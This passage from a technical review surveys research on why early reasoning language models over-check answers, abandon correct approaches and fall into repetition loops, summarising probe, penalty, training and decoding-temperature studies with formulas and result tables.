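The studies also used different models, but researchers have tried both banning words like "Wait" and forcing more checks on QwQ-32B-Preview and on the smallest model distilled from R1. Banning the words left QwQ's AIME score unchanged, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that suppressing a similar list barely hurt the distilled model and saved about 1,000 tokens per response. Zeng and colleagues found that forcing more checks lowered the accuracy of both models. For these two models, at least, both kinds of test suggest that the checks did little to improve accuracy.

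s1 learned to reason by imitating another model's traces, and some models of that kind depend more on the words. When Wang and colleagues applied NoWait to smaller Qwen3 models made by distillation, the models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They lost little on the easiest contest, so the dependence seems to appear mainly on hard problems.

### A signal the models did not use

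Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a model's internal state does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which counts against the idea that models keep checking because they lack this information. They ran QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1 on mathematics and logic problems and divided the traces at words such as "wait". At the end of each part that gave an answer, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right.

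A probe's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the probe's AUC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic problems. The probes were also mostly well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time.

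Zhang, Chen and colleagues then used the probe to decide when that Llama model should stop. Without early stopping, the model solved 88.6% of the competition problems. When they cut each trace at the first answer that the probe rated above 0.85, it solved 88.2% with about 24% fewer tokens. A stricter threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Cutting every trace after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at similar token use.

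The title slightly overstates the finding. A probe can do well partly by recognizing easy problems, on which most answers are right, without detecting anything about a particular answer. It also needs thousands of labelled examples, and what it learns doesn't always transfer to other subjects. The probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.56 on logic, barely better than guessing. The experiment does show that the traces often continued well past the point where information inside the model could have justified stopping.

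A probe can read the signal even if the model doesn't use it to decide when to stop, because the probe is trained only to read that signal. The model's choice between ending the trace and writing "Wait" depends on what its own training rewarded. An outcome reward is the same for a right answer whether the model checks it once or ten times, so it does little to train the model to use the signal when deciding whether to stop.

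The text itself may also make the model more likely to keep checking, whatever the hidden state indicates about the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that inserting one "wait" into a trace of the smallest distilled model made further ones up to 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions.

### When checking was worth it

Checks have more errors to correct on hard problems. Chen and colleagues used mostly easier sets, where the first solution was usually right already. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer, which lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on AIME 2025, the hardest set for that model. The detector caused some of this loss. On AIME 2024, the model's first answers were right 81.7% of the time, but the stopped runs scored only 77.9%, so the detector must sometimes have stopped the model too soon.

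Difficulty doesn't fully explain the gains either. Across the eight models Kang and colleagues studied, accuracy rose from first answer to final answer by an average of about 6 points on a set of olympiad problems and 3.8 on the relatively easy MATH500, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. Models make more errors on hard problems, which leaves more for a check to correct, but they may be no better at finding those errors than at avoiding them.

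d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results show how much low starting accuracy can help. They gave their smallest model a second try at each mathematics problem, with the added instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second try repaired 50,574 answers and spoiled 23,500. That works out to about 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. The model gained only because it had twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and at the same rates, a model that began above roughly 50% would have lost accuracy. The gains were larger on problems where the model's token probabilities were most spread out, which suggests reserving second tries for uncertain cases.

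Training can make checks more selective, but copying good examples may not be enough. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on sets of traces that included a successful correction for anywhere from 0% to 100% of the problems. The proportion made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the next candidate answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time across all the sets.

Methods that train correction more directly have done better. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes models correct themselves mainly on harder problems, where their first reasoning is likely to fail. With this method, more correction generally went with better performance, but some rival methods corrected often and still scored worse. *REIN*'s reflection was about twelve times as likely to change a wrong draft into a right one as the reverse,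 a selectivity that the early models lacked.

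## Why did models interrupt themselves and drop correct approaches?

Early reasoning models often changed approach every few hundred tokens, even when the current approach could have worked. They switched much more often in wrong answers than in right ones, partly because hard problems produce both more switching and more mistakes. Simply discouraging switches has usually raised accuracy by only a few points.

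Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, called this habit "underthinking" and measured it in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on three difficult problem sets: the level 5 problems of MATH500, AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They first read QwQ's responses and listed expressions that signalled a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such expressions in every response and judge whether each marked a real change, and counted the text between two real changes as one thought.

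On AIME 2024, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches between thoughts. Because switches increased more than tokens did, length alone doesn't account for the extra switching. Two conventional models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

### The underthinking score

In one example, QwQ was given a problem whose equations describe two ellipses. It recognized this in its first thought, which could have led to the answer, but abandoned that thought after 411 tokens. It then went through 24 more thoughts involving algebra, geometry and optimization, and ended its 7,681-token response with a guess.

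The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after its first correct thought:

ξ_UT = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong answers, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in wrong answer *i*, and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer scores 0. The ellipse example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. These are the averages, as percentages:

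| Test | QwQ accuracy | QwQ score | R1 accuracy | R1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | 84.3% | 58.2 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 48.3 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

R1 was more accurate on all three sets but had the worse underthinking score on two. Its better underthinking score on the third, AIME 2024, was calculated from only eight wrong answers.

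### How many wrong answers contained a correct thought?

Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one correct thought. To identify these, they gave two models distilled from R1 the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and had each model rate its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating.

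The researchers checked this method on the final thoughts of 90 QwQ responses. It recognized 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 wrong ones, so it passed about 18% of the wrong thoughts as correct. That is a serious problem for a claim about *at least one* correct thought. If a response contains six thoughts, all wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that the method passes at least one is 1 − 0.818⁶, or 70%. Errors on the same problem probably aren't independent, which would lower this figure, but early, unfinished thoughts may be harder to judge than final ones, which would raise it. The share of responses judged to contain a correct thought is therefore weak evidence of how often models dropped a correct approach. The underthinking score has the same weakness, since mistakenly passing a first thought can move a response's score from 0 to nearly 1.

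A stricter definition gives a much lower figure, though on a different task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive visual puzzles and counted a correct solution only if the reasoning reached all or most of it and supported it with an observation or calculation. In 36 failed attempts (19.8% of all failures), the models met this standard but still rejected the solution. They also made up an observation in 86% of these 36 attempts.

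In another experiment, described in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted a full correct solution into a model's trace as if the model had written it, so they didn't need to judge the model's own thoughts. The models often doubted the solution afterward and sometimes discarded it. They could therefore drop even a complete, correct approach, although an inserted solution may be easier to reject than one that follows from the model's own earlier steps.

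### Did switching cause the wrong answers?

Wang and colleagues recognized that a model might switch often because it doesn't understand the problem. They used the judges to separate the two cases, treating a wrong answer with a correct thought as underthinking and one without a correct thought as a lack of understanding. This only partly works, because the judges make errors and because QwQ may not have been able to finish a thought that another model can finish when shown the answer.

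Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, including R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the steps in failed or abandoned attempts. In all ten models, traces with a smaller share of these steps were more likely to be correct.

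Feng and colleagues then edited 80 of R1's wrong traces. They cut each trace off just after a failed attempt and had R1 continue it eight times, then deleted the failed attempt and repeated the test. Deleting the first failed attempt raised accuracy from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. Because every trace had originally ended in a wrong answer, removing almost any part might have helped. Still, the result suggests that failed attempts influence what the model writes after it has moved on. If so, some of the harm comes from pursuing bad approaches rather than from abandoning good ones.

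Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, tested Qwen3-8B, a model newer than R1, on puzzles that a program can solve exactly, so they could check whether an abandoned approach could still have led to a solution. The puzzles were logic grids, planning tasks such as stacking blocks, and the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. When the model changed approach with a word like "alternatively", the approach it left could no longer lead to a solution half of the time.

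The main harm from abandoning a viable hypothesis was wasted tokens. In a typical case, the model spent 21% of the trace away from the abandoned branch. The odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times those for other traces of the same length on the same task, because the model usually came back or found another route. Comparing traces of equal length may hide some of the harm, since detours make traces longer. The rate of abandonment did not fall as model size increased from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

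Leaving a *finished* solution was riskier. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a complete correct solution, and the model rarely returned to it. *Thinking Past the Answer* also found that models often moved from an early right answer to a wrong final one, mainly because of errors in logic or in reading images, and seldom because of arithmetic mistakes.

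### Penalizing switch words

If premature switching causes wrong answers, preventing it should correct some of them. Wang and colleagues tried this with a thought-switching penalty, which lowers the scores of switch tokens for a set period after each thought begins:

ẑ(t, v) = z(t, v) − α if *v* is a switch token and t < Ψ + β

ẑ(t, v) = z(t, v) otherwise

Here z(t, v) is the model's raw score for token *v* at position *t*, and Ψ is the position where the current thought began. The researchers tested different penalty strengths (α) and durations (β) on older AIME problems and chose α = 3 and β = 600. At temperature 1, subtracting 3 from a token's score divides its odds by e³, or about 20. A switch word with a 50% chance of being next falls to about 5%, but one with a 99% chance falls only to 83%, so the model can still switch thoughts when a switch word is very likely.

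| Model | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switch tokens per response | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH500, level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

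Accuracy rose every time, but not in proportion to the reduction in switching. QwQ gained most on AIME 2024, where its switch tokens fell by only 14%, while R1's fell by 59% and its accuracy rose by one point. If switching were the main cause of failure, the larger reductions should have helped more. Telling R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

The penalty also discourages switching whether the current approach is good or bad, and *ARBOR*'s results suggest that many switches are justified. Models already have trouble abandoning bad ideas. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their traces.

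### Discouraging only harmful switches

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) tries to intervene only when the abandoned thought looks promising. When the reasoning model writes a word like "alternatively", a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps scores the preceding thought. If the score is above 0.7, the program rewinds to the end of that thought, adds a sentence encouraging the reasoning model to explore it further, and lets it continue. The program does this at most three times per problem.

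This intervention reportedly raised the accuracy of the smallest model distilled from R1 on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% using the thought-switching penalty. QwQ-32B rose from 79.5% to 86.7%. Intervening selectively seemed to matter, because intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered the small model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%.

However, these gains depend on setting the threshold to exactly 0.70. At 0.69 or 0.71, the small model scored only 30.0%, and QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, which is worse than without SmartSwitch. A useful measure of promise shouldn't fail when the threshold changes by 0.01. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 runs, but all ten of its main AIME results with SmartSwitch match a whole number of problems out of 30, as scores from a single run would. The improvement may therefore be partly due to luck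 in choosing the threshold.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to recognize when to continue. They split its responses into thoughts at switch phrases and at points where its next-token probabilities are unusually spread out. For each thought, they give the model only the question and that thought, suppress words such as "wait" and "but", and let it finish. If it reaches the right answer, they keep the thought as promising.

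Each promising thought then has two continuations: the new one, *w*, which carries the thought through, and the original one, *l*, which switches away. Training minimizes

−log σ( (β/|w|) · log π(w) − (β/|l|) · log π(l) − γ )

In this formula, π is the probability the model assigns to a continuation after the question and the thought, |w| and |l| are the lengths in tokens, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, unrelated to the penalty's duration, sets how strongly differences affect the loss, and γ is the margin by which the score of *w* should exceed that of *l*. The loss falls as finishing the thought becomes relatively more likely. Dividing by length matters because the finished version is usually much shorter.

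This test of a promising thought improves on the earlier judges because the model must finish the thought itself without seeing the answer. It still can't show that the thought led to the success, because on an easier problem the model might have succeeded from almost any starting point.

Peng and colleagues compared their method with the thought-switching penalty on MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and a set of programming problems. The table shows averages across the four tests.

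| Model | Accuracy, unmodified | With penalty | With SteadyThought | Change in tokens, SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 57.3% | −30.0% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 79.7% | 80.9% | 82.0% | −19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% | −34.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 84.9% | 87.8% | −20.4% |

The penalty barely changed response length in these tests and lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.1% to 58.3%. SteadyThought's clearest benefit is shorter responses. Its largest accuracy gain, four points for Qwen3-8B, comes mostly from programming, where the penalty and two other methods also produced gains of 8 to 12 points.

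After SteadyThought training, models recovered more often when they had to continue from a wrong first thought. The recovery rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B. SEAL, a blunter method that pushes the model's hidden states away from switching, cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.8% to 35.5% on three tests outside mathematics and programming.

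### Too much checking on easy problems, too little exploration on hard ones

QwQ solved 2+3 thirteen times, yet it abandoned a workable approach to the ellipse problem after 411 tokens. Both could result from a habit of switching approaches at similar intervals whether a problem is easy or hard. In Wang and colleagues' tests, QwQ's switch tokens, such as "alternatively", came an average of 446 tokens apart on level 5 of MATH500, 357 on GPQA Diamond and 460 on AIME 2024, although its accuracy ranged from 83% down to 38%. Its first solution to an elementary-school word problem averaged only 287 tokens, so at the same pace it would usually reach the answer before switching and then start an unnecessary second solution. On a competition problem that takes thousands of tokens to solve, switching would interrupt the first solution.

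Models adjusted the length of their responses to difficulty, but unreliably. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small models, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and a further-trained version of it. For over 60% of questions, the shortest of the ten answers was correct. Both models wrote more on moderately harder questions, but not consistently on the hardest. The distilled model averaged 7,387 tokens on competition questions that only the other model ever solved, and 6,500 on those that neither ever solved. The other model showed no such drop on the questions it failed. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off some of the longest answers.

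*Think How to Think* (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with a conventional model of the same size. The distilled model's responses were around 400% longer on both GSM8K and the harder MATH500, but its accuracy was 5.3% higher on GSM8K and 22.4% higher on MATH500. Equal percentage growth still adds more tokens to responses on harder problems, so the paper's speculation that reasoning models fail to perceive how complex a task is goes too far.

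## Why did models get stuck repeating themselves?

Early reasoning models mostly got stuck at steps they had not learned well. At such a step, the model often gave more probability to restating the problem or starting over than to any single way forward, so at low temperature it could make the same useless move every time. Each repetition then made another more likely. Raising the temperature broke up most loops, but it did not make the model better at the step where it got stuck.

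### How often models looped

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the rates at temperature 0:

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
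| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

QwQ-32B was the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B. Most of its loops must therefore come from imperfect copying, which Pipis and colleagues call "errors in learning". They did not test R1 itself, so the same comparison can't be made for R1's students.

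The strict definition of a loop helps exclude harmless repetition. When the researchers looked instead for any 10 tokens that appeared 10 times, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all of the additional cases they read were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

Most models looped more on hard problems. Pipis and colleagues used accuracy at temperature 0.8 to pick the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems for each model. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its hard problems and 13% of its easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often solved the problem and then got stuck announcing the answer, with lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text." So a hard step is a common cause of loops, but not the only one.

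### Did larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less in each family they tested at several sizes. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant correlation between looping and model size, but its tables suggest that the relationship depends on the kind of loop.

They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. Duan and colleagues counted numerical loops, in which the same digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, separately from statement loops, in which the same sentences repeat. These are some of the results at temperature 0.6:

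| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (conventional) | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (conventional) | 24.8% | 0.6% |

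Numerical loops were common in every type of model, including base models, but statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. At this temperature, the open reasoning models had statement loop rates of 4% to 45%, while no base or instruction-tuned model exceeded 3%.

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger. In both families, the 32-billion-parameter model had fewer of them than the smallest model at all three temperatures tested. But in Qwen3, numerical loops became more common with size, so the total stayed roughly level at temperature 0.6. AIME problems seldom ask for long strings of digits, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen few numerical loops.

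Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no task requires more than 500 digits, but one of the sample tasks asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. That root is exactly 9,999, so the correct response ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would count as looping. The paper doesn't report how many tasks have this flaw. If many do, a larger model could score worse because it completes more of the calculations.

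Duan and colleagues also ran every open model with a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used, while Pipis and colleagues used none. Duan and colleagues compared models from different families, where training can matter more than size. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the May 2025 update of R1 looped on 15% of LoopBench tasks, compared with 50% for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the original R1.

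*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses a third definition: a trace loops if it keeps resuming from a point it has already found to be wrong. Among failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, larger models again looped less. For loops of reasoning, as opposed to loops of digits, the evidence suggests that larger models within a family loop less.

Duan and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2025, which had statement loops on fewer than 5% of tasks. Numerical loops were more frequent, exceeding 15% in four of the eight model settings in the paper's table. The paper's text overstates their frequency, stating that most commercial models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 exceeded 15%.

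### When starting over is easier than going on

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning could cause loops. In one, a step forward is harder to learn than a step back, such as restating the question. A restatement looks much the same in every problem, so a student model learns it quickly, but the next step of a proof is different each time. A student that can't tell which step is right divides its probability among several candidates, and each may end up less likely than the restatement.

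They prove this for a simple case. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In situation *i*, the teacher takes the correct step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy step a₀, such as starting over, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities, q₀ to qₙ, for all of them. Training adjusts these to minimize the average loss

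ℓ = −p · log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · Σᵢ log qᵢ

The probabilities must add up to 1, and a loss of this form is lowest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. The result is

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The easy step keeps its full probability, while the probability of each correct step falls to one *n*th of the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher starts over 30% of the time, so p = 0.3. If the student confuses two possible next steps, it gives each a probability of 0.7/2 = 0.35. This is more than 0.3, so greedy decoding moves forward, although it may choose the wrong step. If the student confuses three or more, each gets at most 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, and greedy decoding starts over. When the student returns to the same point with the same probabilities, it starts over again and loops forever. The teacher would never loop under greedy decoding because it gives the correct step a probability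 of 0.7.

This student has no memory of having been at the same point before. A real language model can use everything it has written, so Pipis and colleagues trained one with about 85 million parameters from scratch to see if it would still loop. (The results below come from an October 2026 revision of the paper. The researchers retrained these models after a reader found that the earlier training had handled filler tokens wrongly.)

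The task was to find a route on a small map called a star graph. The start led to a junction, where the path split into five branches. Each branch led to a dead end, and one of these was the goal. The model received the map as a shuffled list of connections and had to write out a walk from the start to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The junction was the only point with more than one way forward.

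When the branches were long, the model never learned to pick the right one, and it looped much as the simple calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, many walks went back and forth between the start and the junction until they ran out of tokens. Only 5.5% reached the goal, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the branches were shorter, the model learned which one to take, stopped looping and reached the goal almost every time.

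Shrinking the model brought the loops back. On a version of the short map with more possible labels, the full 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding. A two-layer model returned from the junction to the start about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model about 53 times. As in the AIME tests, smaller models looped more and harder problems caused more loops.

One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's AIME traces looks like this kind of loop. In the problem, the letters A to L are split into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that each word has two letters in alphabetical order, at first with varying wording and finally with the same wording.

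Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue it greedily five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check for any of the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. The student could restate the problem easily but rarely produced a useful next step, as the theory predicts. The researchers couldn't list every possible next step and its probability, so the comparison between the map and the trace remains an analogy.

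### When the same mistake keeps coming back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues showed this by keeping the same map but changing the training walks. Each new walk followed a random branch to its end and returned to the start if that branch was wrong. The model only had to learn to give each branch a probability of 0.2.

The model's branch probabilities were close to correct, with errors of up to about 0.05. But a branch that was slightly too likely on one visit to the junction tended to be slightly too likely on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, even if its lead is small, so the model kept going down the same wrong branch. It entered its most-visited branch an average of 11.8 times per walk, and it reached the goal in only 44% of walks.

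The simplest explanation, that the model was copying its own earlier choice, can't account for all of the repetition. The researchers also tracked the second most likely option, which greedy decoding never picks. It was the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the junction, compared with 80% for the most likely option. The model couldn't have been copying a choice it never made, so part of the bias must come from what it learned in training.

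A small change to the training walks removed the loops. The new walks lowered a branch's probability by 0.1 after the first visit and divided that 0.1 among the branches not yet visited. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model never entered a branch twice and always reached the goal. The change is easy to make on a map where a program can tell which branches a walk has tried. In ordinary text, someone would first have to decide when two arguments count as the same branch.

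The two causes can also combine. In another version, the junction had ten branches, and the training walk took the correct one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A model that can't tell the branches apart until it has tried one would recognize a wrong branch after taking it, and would have learned that walks take such a branch 12.5% of the time. It would have to divide the remaining 87.5% among nine branches that look alike, giving each 9.7%. Greedy decoding would therefore return to the branch that had already failed. The trained model behaved much like this, reaching the goal in 15% of walks under greedy decoding and about 80% at temperature 1.

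OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a similar way on another AIME problem, which asks how many eight-digit numbers using each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. It set up the divisibility rule correctly, then left the last digit out of one of its sums and reached a contradiction. It rederived the rule, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times. When Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per model from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, its teacher, QwQ-32B, fixed the error in all 50 and OpenThinker3-1.5B fixed it in 19.

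### How repetition feeds itself

Whatever starts a loop, each repetition makes the next one more likely, as it did in older models such as GPT-2. In both AIME traces described above, the model's next-token probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began. As the loop continued, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1.

A small amount of repetition in the training data can be enough to cause looping. Pipis and colleagues reused the map with the hard junction and replaced one training walk in 1,000 with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. Early in a walk, the trained model behaved almost as before. But once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1, whereas without the back-and-forth training walks it stayed near 0.3. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34.

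A rough calculation shows why so few examples matter. Suppose that one walk in 1,000 loops forever and the rest go back with probability 0.3 at each visit. A walk that has returned five times in a row has a 29% chance of being endless. After ten returns, the chance is 99.4%, so a model that had learned these statistics perfectly would predict another return with near certainty. Text on the internet includes some passages that repeat many times, so a model may learn that text that has repeated itself ten times usually keeps repeating.

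Duan and colleagues studied what changes inside two models, Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, when a loop begins. Entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible, fell sharply towards zero at the start of a loop. After enough repetitions, the hidden state for a given word was also almost identical from one repetition to the next.

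Duan and colleagues suggest that attention keeps the loop going. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In these models it was concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which causes no trouble in normal writing. But in a loop the recent tokens are all repetition, so the model predicts its next words mainly from copies of the same passage. This explanation is plausible, but they only observed the attention pattern and did not change it to see whether the loop would end.

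Statement loops usually began before the wording repeated. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping traces into 200 groups with similar hidden states. The traces they show started cycling through the same few groups well before any sentence was repeated word for word. One such group contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", and neither does much to advance the solution. Words such as "but" and "wait" were also unusually frequent just before a loop. Duan and colleagues treat these words as a trigger, but they could equally be a symptom that the model is struggling.

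A long run of repetition may trap a model that would not have started the loop itself. Later in the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck checking the same sets of three digits. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, took over at that point under greedy decoding, it looped in all five continuations, although it had escaped every time from the earlier contradiction. The text contained much more circular reasoning by then, which may have influenced QwQ-32B's output. But the two takeovers also happened at different steps of the problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

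### Why a higher temperature was only a partial fix

Raising the temperature reduced looping in nearly every test. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the share of LoopBench tasks that ended in a loop fell from 92% at temperature 0.1 to 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception. Its statement loops became rarer, but its numerical loops roughly doubled, and its total fell only from 53% to 48%.

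The calculation with five confused steps shows how a higher temperature reduces looping. At temperature 1, the model restarts 30% of the time, the same rate as its teacher. It restarts 48% of the time at temperature 0.5, 90% at 0.2 and 100% at 0. But even at temperature 1, it takes the correct step only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher, so when it doesn't restart, it usually takes a wrong step.

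Pipis and colleagues measured this wandering on the map with long branches, using training walks that sometimes tried a wrong branch. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal only 72% of the time, within a token limit that allowed the teacher to succeed almost always.

Raising the temperature worked much better where the learned errors were small. On the map where the model only had to choose branches at random, every temperature above 0 that the researchers tried raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Real models seem to have both small and large errors. The OpenThinker3 models looped very little at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

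Many programs also use top-p sampling, which can cancel the benefit of temperature. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. If one token alone reaches the threshold, it is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. If every position in a loop is locked, the loop can't end, because no randomness remains in the choice of tokens.

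They tested eleven models by repeating sentences and other short passages up to 200 times and calculating the probability of each next token. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a top-p threshold of 0.9 locked 88% of the passages by the end. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p raised this to 95%, because any token with an original probability of at least 82.3% then reaches the threshold. No passages locked without a threshold.

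However, removing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for tables, lists and other structured text at temperature 0.6, 59 of 360 responses looped until they hit the length limit with the usual thresholds, and 53 did without them. Without the thresholds, the model could escape a loop, but the chance was too small. If each token in a loop has a 99.99% chance of continuing it, the loop has a 74% chance of lasting another 3,000 tokens.

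### Penalizing repetition

A more direct remedy is to lower the scores of tokens that the model has already used. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried three such penalties at temperature 0.6 in *Word Salad Chopper*. A repeat penalty scales down the score of every used token, a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. The baseline scores match those of the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

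| Setting | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Repeat penalty | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
| Presence penalty | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency penalty | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

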